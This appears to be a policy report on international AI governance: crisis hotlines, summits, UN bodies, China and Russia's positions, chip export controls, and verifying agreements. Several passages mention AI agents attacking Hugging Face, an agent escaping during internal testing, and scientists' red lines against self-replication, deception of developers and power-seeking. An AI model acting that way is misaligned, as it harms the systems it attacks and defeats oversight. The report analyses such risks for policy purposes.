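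China and the United States have had a direct telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its hotlines to Beijing, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, six months before it refused the call about the spy balloon. The lines worked, but China's leaders seem to regard contact as something they can withdraw to show displeasure, while American officials want it most when relations are at their worst.

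A communication line can also lapse quietly. The 2024 Geneva talks were the first between the American and Chinese governments on AI. An official of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side, and a department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The arrangement ended with the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The new dialogue depends heavily on Bessent and He, so it could also lapse when either leaves office. Career officials with a permanent duty desk would make that less likely.

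Routine messages would help too. If the two desks exchanged a test message every day, each would learn within a day that the other had stopped answering, rather than during an emergency. Lower-level notices would serve the same purpose and give the staff practice with real cases. None of this could force Beijing or Washington to answer in a crisis, but an official who has spoken to the same counterpart every week for a year may find it easier to pick up the phone.

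Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the two governments can agree on much more than they did in September. Other experts told VOA that the dialogue could start with exchanging information about recent incidents. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases would be suitable because their outlines are already public. Officials could go through each case day by day as if the victim had been in the other country, and compare when they would have expected a message and what they would have done if none had come.

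## Should the G7 act first, or a forum that includes China and Russia?

The G7 is a better place than the United Nations to agree on how to test models, because its members trust one another more and most of them already have institutes that do the testing. But it can achieve little without the United States, and it cannot bind China. Wider forums have included both countries, but only with texts that commit them to very little. The most practical course is probably for allies to agree on technical methods, let anyone use them, and talk to rivals separately about accidents.

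### Why size matters

Suppose a draft agreement requires governments to test every frontier model before release, and each government has a 95% chance of accepting it. If any one government can block the agreement, a group of seven will adopt it about 70% of the time, a group of 28 about 24% of the time, and a group of 88 about 1% of the time. Real governments influence one another, and some refusals matter far more than others, but this is roughly why negotiators in a large group tend to soften a text until nobody objects.

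Allies can also discuss a model's weaknesses more freely than rivals can, and they can offer access to frontier models to countries that follow common standards. At the Evian summit in June 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he hoped such standards would help countries secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). A country that ignored the standards might then lose access to American models or chips. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted China excluded from cooperation on models and chips.

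The main argument for a wide forum is coverage. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Adding China to a group that includes the United States would therefore raise the group's share from at least 75% to at least 90%, while a group without either country would have at most 10%. Russia's share is within that 10%, so the case for including it rests more on its armed forces and its UN Security Council veto than on its models.

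Legitimacy also matters, because most countries will only ever use foreign models and have more reason to follow rules for those models if they helped to write the rules.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. Over that time the number of signatories rose, while the promises on testing became weaker.

| Summit | Who signed | Who did not | Promise on model testing |
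|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia did not attend | Developers have a special responsibility for safety, including through testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement | China attended but did not sign | Governments would work on shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain refused | Nothing new |
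| Delhi, February 2026 | At least 86 countries, including the United States, China and Russia | No G7 member stayed out | Voluntary principles only |

The most concrete promise at the Bletchley summit came from a smaller meeting on the second day, which did not include China. Ten countries, the EU and leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release.

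Companies went further than governments at Seoul. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds by the Paris summit, but governments did not agree on any there. Britain said that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security sufficiently. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation.

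China and Russia both signed the declaration at Delhi, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Russia among the signatories. More governments then endorsed the text, and a few days later Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported a total of 89 countries and the EU.

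Size alone does not explain the weaker texts. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris, and France and India cared more than Britain had about investment and access to the technology. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which also breaks the pattern. The 22 leaders who endorsed it came from countries as varied as Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

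That is a much stronger text than any the G7 has produced, and it comes from a group three times as large. But the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Governments can more easily demand mandatory tests when few of the companies that must take them are based in their countries.

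### What the United Nations has produced

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others can discuss it.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, chosen from candidates in 140 countries. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States objected to any UN role in governing AI.

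Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its preliminary report, published just before the Dialogue, covered seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Tanner and colleagues summarise one finding directly relevant to testing: the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. In September the panel published a brief on safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

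The Dialogue has an even softer mandate. Its purpose is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026). The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 countries sent delegations, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports. More than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

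The session ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, but no negotiated commitments. The co-chairs recorded wide support for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, for protecting children and human rights, and for sharing knowledge. The more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand help explain why testing was not the main result. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That preference is understandable for governments of countries with no frontier developer and few AI engineers.

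At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several participants considered the meeting the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, but others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel will probably be more useful for model safety, because American, Chinese and Kenyan officials can all cite the same report even if they draw different conclusions from it.

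### Has the G7 been any faster?

At Evian, Emmanuel Macron promised a platform on which a few democracies would define standards for frontier models. Ministers were to work out the details in September, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts that month about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, but that no one had launched it by 22 September.

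The G7 digital ministers finally met online on 20 October. France issued a chair's statement, which does not need every member's signature. It names a high-level group on frontier AI as one option for improving coordination, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The group would have to connect four existing G7 channels, run by digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. The ministers also agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

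Four months after Evian, seven friendly governments had only an option and an agreement to consider something. The small membership did not help because the United States, the most important member, had doubts. That same autumn, the White House temporarily kept new models from Britain's testers. The claims that allies agree faster and share secrets more easily are true only when Washington wants to do both.

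France went ahead with a different group. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch copy of the Paris call of November, lists nine governments: the original six plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which joined later. The nine include four of the seven G7 members. Unlike the Canadian version, the Dutch copy includes "verification" among the priorities on which the signatories want quick results. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

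OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that signed the call, so it covers far more of the frontier than the list of countries suggests. However, Google, Meta and China did not sign, and the signatories set no common limits on risk. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA complained that the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The forums compared

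| Forum | Membership | Binding force on AI | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | None | No | No, though it belonged to the G8 until 2014 |
| OECD | 38 countries, and 46 in its Global Partnership on AI | None, only recommendations and voluntary reports | No | No |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | None | Signed at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi | Signed at Delhi |
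| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | Yes | Yes |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Dialogue open to all 193 members | None | Yes | Yes |

The third column shows why not to expect too much from any of them. The nearest thing to a binding international text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which obliges the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A group of mostly European countries and their partners drew it up without China or Russia, and it does not require common tests of frontier models.

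The G20 shows that a wide forum can agree quickly when the text suits the most powerful members. At a two-day meeting in North Carolina in 2026, ministers adopted principles that favour existing rules for each industry over new ones for AI, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the forum for AI standards proposed at Evian to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. But the G20 created that board, and China and Russia belong to it, so his model is not limited to democracies.

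### Methods among allies, a line to rivals

A middle course would divide the work. Allied institutes would agree on testing methods, as the network of AI safety institutes has begun to do, and publish them for anyone to use, but they would keep dangerous test questions to themselves. Washington and Beijing would use their incident channel for accidents, even if they agreed on nothing else.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code alone and then invited others to support it, and by August 2026 the Friends Group had grown to 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬. The October statement also mentions the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. China and Russia are members of both, so a testing method that started among allies could become a standard that Chinese and Russian experts had voted on.

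Allies could cooperate more closely among themselves. An essay in *G7 France*, a publication for the Evian summit, proposes that G7 governments accept one another's assessments of high-risk AI agents before release. A company that had passed a test in Japan would not need to repeat it in Canada. This would save money and reward companies for taking the test. But each government would have to trust the others' institutes, and the United States and China seem unlikely to trust each other's soon.

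One weakness is that only the United States has the new line to Beijing. If a Chinese agent broke into a French hospital, France would have to use its own diplomats or hope that the United States passed on what it knew. Another weakness is that the two camps may develop separate tests. Tanner and colleagues record that in July a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating foundation models. If African or Latin American countries adopt one set of methods and Europe another, their results will be hard to compare.

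The 2027 presidencies may favour the wider forum. The United States will chair the G7, while Britain will chair the G20 and plans to put AI high on the agenda, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain could bring the allied institutes' methods to a meeting with China and Russia, although the principles from North Carolina suggest that it would have to make only modest requests.

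### Would rivals adopt rules they did not write?

China has little reason to adopt a standard from a group that met partly to keep it behind, and 29 countries have already signed an agreement to establish the AI organisation that China proposed. Even allies have doubts about rules set by others. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI, told POLITICO after the Evian lunch that owning and enforcing standards can make American firms impossible to challenge abroad.

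The OECD adopted principles on AI in May 2019, and less than three weeks later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. This gives some grounds for optimism, but the principles were easy to agree to because they were general and imposed no duties.

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that failed to comply risked being put on a blacklist that made banks wary of them, as Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) explains. The task force blacklisted Russia in 2000. Russia passed a law against money laundering the next year, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. China joined in 2007. Similarly, a committee of central banks from a few rich countries agreed on bank capital rules in 1988. More than 100 countries eventually copied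 the rules, and China and Russia joined the committee in 2009.

These cases answer the objection only in part. Russia needed foreign banks and had no other financial system to turn to. China has strong models of its own and gives many of them away, so the threat of losing access to American models is much weaker, though the threat of losing access to chips may be stronger. Outsiders also took a long time to join the task force. Russia joined 14 years after it was founded and China 18 years after, while AI developers now replace their leading models every few months.

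Allies could shorten the wait by asking Chinese experts to comment on a draft before finalizing it. This would carry little risk if the draft covered how to record a test's settings, but a great deal if it covered how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

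## What would China and Russia agree to?

China would probably accept narrow agreements on accidents, misuse and human control of weapons, because it would give up little by doing so. So far it has shown no interest in limits on its models or foreign inspections of its laboratories. Russia readily signs general declarations but has voted against UN resolutions on military AI. It has no model near the frontier, so its consent matters mainly for agreements on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

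### China's plan for the world

Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern development, such as data centres, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for a system to test and evaluate risks, different rules for different levels of risk, and shared information about threats and emergencies. G7 members such as Japan or Canada could have proposed most of these safety measures. Like the Hiroshima Code, the plan sets no deadlines and lets governments decide what counts as a serious risk.

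The larger dispute is about who should be in charge. China wants the United Nations at the centre, and in July 2025 it also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

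Xinhua reports that WAICO wants AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no duty to test models or report incidents. China is the only member Xinhua names that has a frontier developer. WAICO may be more useful for training people. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), and several governments had asked for this kind of help when UNIDIR consulted them in 2024.

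António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. His support gives the organisation some standing in countries that the G7 has never consulted.

In the same week, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security and to placing one country's security above that of others. This was a complaint about American restrictions on chips, and it suggests that China would want them eased in return for a more ambitious agreement.

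### What China requires at home

China already makes companies test their models. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. China has a common pass mark, which neither the EU nor the network of AI safety institutes has set.

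However, the pass mark mostly measures other risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. A model could score 95% and still be able to break into a power company. The measures also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

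Chinese officials have begun to address the dangers that worry Western evaluators. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. It covers loss of human control and the misuse of models to make weapons, but creates no legal duties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments that include red-teaming. As with the Hiroshima Code, outsiders cannot verify most of the companies' claims.

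Incident reporting rules are stricter in China than in the United States. Since November 2025, most Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. Beijing may therefore learn more easily than Washington of an accident that it ought to report to other governments, though it might not report it.

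### What the scientists have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. Since October 2023 they have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series whose leading participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. They proposed five "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power in unauthorised ways, help people build weapons of mass destruction, deceive its developers, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.

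At a meeting in Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that outsiders could check. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year later, so the group's concern about cyberattacks was well founded.

These meetings show that experts from both countries can describe the danger in the same words, which makes an official text easier to draft, but they bind no one. The scientists attend because they are already worried, so their agreement is a poor guide to what a general or a trade official in either country would accept. Xi's repeated calls for human control resemble the scientists' language, but this does not prove that the scientists influenced him.

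### Human control, from Lima to Shenzhen

The firmest and narrowest commitment between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement did not cover early-warning systems, which might use AI to warn a president of incoming missiles.

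Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions.

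| Source | What humans would control | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's broader wording | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Bessent, orally |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's narrower wording | The launch of a "major military operation" | Bessent, orally |
| Shenzhen, Chinese account | AI in general, "always" | China, in writing, as Xi's own words |

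Bessent's two versions differ a good deal. Many warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. The broader version would seem to forbid such guns if AI controlled them, while the narrower one would allow them. Neither version defines "involved". An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute on a computer's recommendation is involved but has little control over the decisions.

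Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on the AI's recommendations unless there are clear limits. He also thinks researchers lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Officials from both sides could work through such scenarios without revealing any weapon.

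The accounts from Washington and Beijing are compatible, because if AI must always remain under human control, so must military AI. Bessent may have reported an oral agreement that China preferred not to publish, or he may have treated a general remark as a promise. Either way, China could later deny that it had promised anything about its armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

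The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing. Even one sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts would be more useful than Bessent's interview, because each side could hold the other to it.

### Chips on the same agenda

American export controls are the biggest obstacle to a wider agreement. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It came into force three days later, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

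Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but it seemed they could rent time on them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours grew partly to serve this demand, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent. The rule counts linked data centres as one, and it applies equally to companies from Russia and 20 other countries.

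The limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. As a rough estimate, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 750 of them perform about 2.6 × 10²² a day and would need about 390 days to reach 10²⁵, the total at which the EU presumes that a model belongs to its most powerful class. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to run or adapt a model, but not to train a leading one in a competitive time.

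Supporters see this as a safety measure too. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Having fewer companies at the frontier would also mean fewer places where a serious accident could happen. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, but he noted that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. Any success would leave Washington with less to offer or withhold.

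China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV reported that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. The trade truce between China and the US is due for renewal by 10 January 2027. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have signalled they will press for stricter controls.

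The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues US export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act (BIS (2026)). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. He could in principle offer to relax the rule in exchange for Chinese concessions in the talks, but his two roles also make the talks harder, because Chinese officials have to discuss accidents with the man whose department had just helped cut off their companies' computing power.

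The rule may also make American assurances less credible. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that renting the restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A government that has seen Washington reinterpret its rules this way may want any promise on AI spelled out in detail.

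Even so, the timing is some evidence that chip controls do not rule out narrow deals. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety on the day the rule took effect, when he could have cancelled the meeting or dropped AI from it.

The United States now also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Indonesia had joined WAICO four months earlier. If Southeast Asian governments come to see American technology as unreliable, Chinese models and Chinese-led institutions will look more attractive.

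### Is a shared fear enough?

The best reason to expect agreement on accidents is that both governments fear them, so each can want a warning system while trying to win the technological race. Bessent made this argument when he said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI talks and jointly prevent misuse, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

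Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the countries should start with the "low-hanging fruit", a conversation about how each sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Each government would then change its own rules for its own reasons, without having to check on the other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones.

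Chris McGuire doubts that the two governments can go much beyond their September agreement because the race is so close. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. China might accept the leader's rules if it had no hope of catching up, or want a truce if it had already drawn level. It is in neither position, so every proposal raises the question of which country it would slow down.

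A freeze on new models would preserve the American lead, so China would have reason to refuse it. A ceiling slightly above the best American model would let China catch up while American companies waited, so the United States would refuse it. A deal that limits capabilities has to overcome one of these objections, while a deal to exchange warnings avoids both.

McGuire and the optimists therefore disagree less than they seem to. He agrees that talks can help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, while the optimists do not expect shared technology or common rules for AI. They differ over whether small agreements will lead to larger ones. By late November, two months after the summit, the two governments had reached an oral understanding on military AI and promised to write an action plan for the whole relationship. This is some progress, but it still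 fits McGuire's estimate. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

Secrecy makes progress harder because the most useful information about an accident often concerns the abilities of an unreleased model, which is also what a rival most wants to know. In November 2026, allegations of Chinese espionage around Nvidia added to American suspicion, although Bessent said the subject did not come up between the two presidents. A Chinese official who spoke openly about a failure at DeepSeek would probably similarly worry about how American intelligence agencies would use the information.

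### What has Russia supported and opposed?

Russia's record at the United Nations differs from China's, especially on weapons.

| UN General Assembly vote | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, December 2023 (152 to 4) | Against | Abstained | For |
| Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, December 2024 (159 to 2) | Against | For | For |
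| Members of the scientific panel on AI, February 2026 (117 to 2) | For | For | Against |

In the second vote, only North Korea joined Russia. The first two resolutions asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and banned nothing, which makes Russia's opposition more striking. Russian diplomats argued that these subjects belonged with an existing group of experts in Geneva. It works by consensus, so Russia can block any result it dislikes. In its papers for the group, Russia has accepted that humans should control weapons but insisted that each state should decide how.

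Russia is much more willing to support civilian texts that emphasise sovereignty and development. It signed the Delhi declaration and helped found WAICO. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, signed for Russia, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Russia also works through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. In December 2024 Vladimir Putin announced a network linking the AI associations of BRICS members and other interested countries. The BRICS leaders' statement on AI, issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, gave the United Nations the central role and stressed access to technology and respect for national rules, but it contains no common tests for frontier models. Russia consistently favours forums where it has a veto or is among friendly states, and texts that do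 not restrict its armed forces.

Russia has a weak bargaining position because it has little computing power and no model in Arena's top ten. The bank Sber develops the GigaChat models. Its main competitor, Yandex, said in 2025 that it had built YandexGPT 5 Pro from a model that Alibaba had published. Putin has called home-grown language models a matter of national sovereignty, but for now Russian developers depend partly on models that Chinese companies publish. An agreement that persuaded Chinese companies to test open-weight models more carefully would therefore affect Russia even if it did not sign.

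Russia would still matter in a crisis. It can use other countries' models for cyberattacks, and it has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads.

### The three-way declaration and the end of New START

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Chinese state media had said that the three would discuss AI, according to LB.ua's *Путін Сі та Трамп ухвалили спільну декларацію* (2026). The declaration does not mention it. Its four points, in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), are as follows:

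1. The three countries will seek to reform the United Nations.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They agree that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

The Russian version, in Interfax's *Текст: Декларация глав России, Китая и США* (2026), has the same four points. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The declaration sets no date for the nuclear dialogue, although Wang Yi said the three countries' officials would stay in contact.

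That dialogue is the most natural place to bring Russia into an agreement on AI. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China made its joint statement with Washington in 2024. Russia joined neither. A one-sentence joint promise of human control from the three Shenzhen leaders would not limit any weapons or require inspections. It would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot see who or what takes part in a launch decision.

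The precedent for anything more demanding is discouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, The New Indian Express reported. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The two countries could not preserve an agreement on warheads, which are physical objects they had decades of practice in counting, so they are unlikely to reach one on software that a company can copy in minutes.

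The treaty failed because of the war in Ukraine and Trump's wish for a new deal that included China, not because counting was impossible. China has just over 600 warheads and sees no reason to accept limits alongside two countries that each have more than eight times as many. It will probably reason the same way about AI for as long as it is behind. UDN reported that Trump acknowledged the difficulty on his way home, saying it is very hard for anyone to declare that they have 4,000 nuclear weapons and will give up half.

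### From likely to unlikely

The ranking below is a judgement based on this record. It starts with the agreements that reveal least and limit nobody.

| Possible agreement | China | Russia | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on risks and past incidents | Very likely | Likely | They commit nobody, and China has already begun them with the United States |
| Working rules for the incident channel | Likely | Not a party | Both sides want to avoid a mistaken retaliation, but they must agree on a threshold |
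| A statement that humans decide on nuclear use | Agreed in 2024 | Possible | It limits no weapon, and the three-way nuclear dialogue could adopt it |
| Common methods for testing models | Possible | Possible | Both belong to the international standards bodies, though they would withhold sensitive tests |
| A written rule on human involvement in major military operations | Possible | Unlikely | China has supported the general idea, while Russia wants each state to decide for itself |
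| Joint action against criminals who use AI | Possible | Unlikely | The interest is shared, but investigators would have to exchange intelligence |
| A joint safety laboratory | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Chip controls and fear of espionage stand in the way, and CERN itself broke with Russia in 2024 |
| Limits on training or releasing models | Unlikely | Unlikely | Any limit favours either the leader or the country catching up |
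| Foreign inspections of AI laboratories | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Inspectors might learn the secrets that each side most wants to protect |

Common testing methods rank above a military rule because technical experts can work on them without involving their leaders, and a Chinese institute has already invited foreign organisations to pool their tools. A serious accident could move the military rule and the limits on models up the list, just as the Cuban missile crisis made the hotline between Washington and Moscow a higher priority. It could also move them down if one government blamed the other for the damage.

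## Could an agreement be verified?

Governments could already verify an agreement to pool money for AI research, but not one that limits how companies train their models. Researchers have outlined plausible ways to check large training runs in known data centres, and some think these methods could work within a few years. However, nobody has shown a reliable way to find a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips, and finding one will get harder as developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

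### Why a model is harder to count than a missile

In the 1970s American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs. A silo took a long time to build and had only one use. A model, by contrast, is a file, and one with a trillion parameters fits on a drive the size of a phone if each parameter takes up one byte. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warned that someone who trained a model in breach of a rule could then copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Inspectors cannot prove that every copy has been deleted, so destroying a model is harder to verify than destroying a missile, which they can watch being cut up. Most proposals therefore concentrate on training, which still needs many specialised chips.

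A data centre full of AI chips looks the same from outside whether it is training a model to design medicines or to attack computer networks, because only the code and data differ. To tell which, an inspector would have to examine what the company most wants to keep secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Unlike an inspector counting warheads, one who can read a model's parameters may be able to steal the whole product.

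### Four things an inspector must establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task into four checks:

1. The company trained and used its models in the way it declared.
2. The declared work complied with the rule.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no undeclared data centres.

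Suppose a treaty requires companies to test whether every large model can help with biological weapons. A company could test one model and release another, or ignore a bad result. It could also train a second model in the same building or in a warehouse that nobody knows about. Any one of these could be enough to evade the treaty, so the whole system is only roughly as reliable as its weakest check.

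### The main methods

The table covers the main methods that researchers have proposed. Some already exist, but no international agreement uses them to check AI.

| Method | What it can detect | How to evade it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
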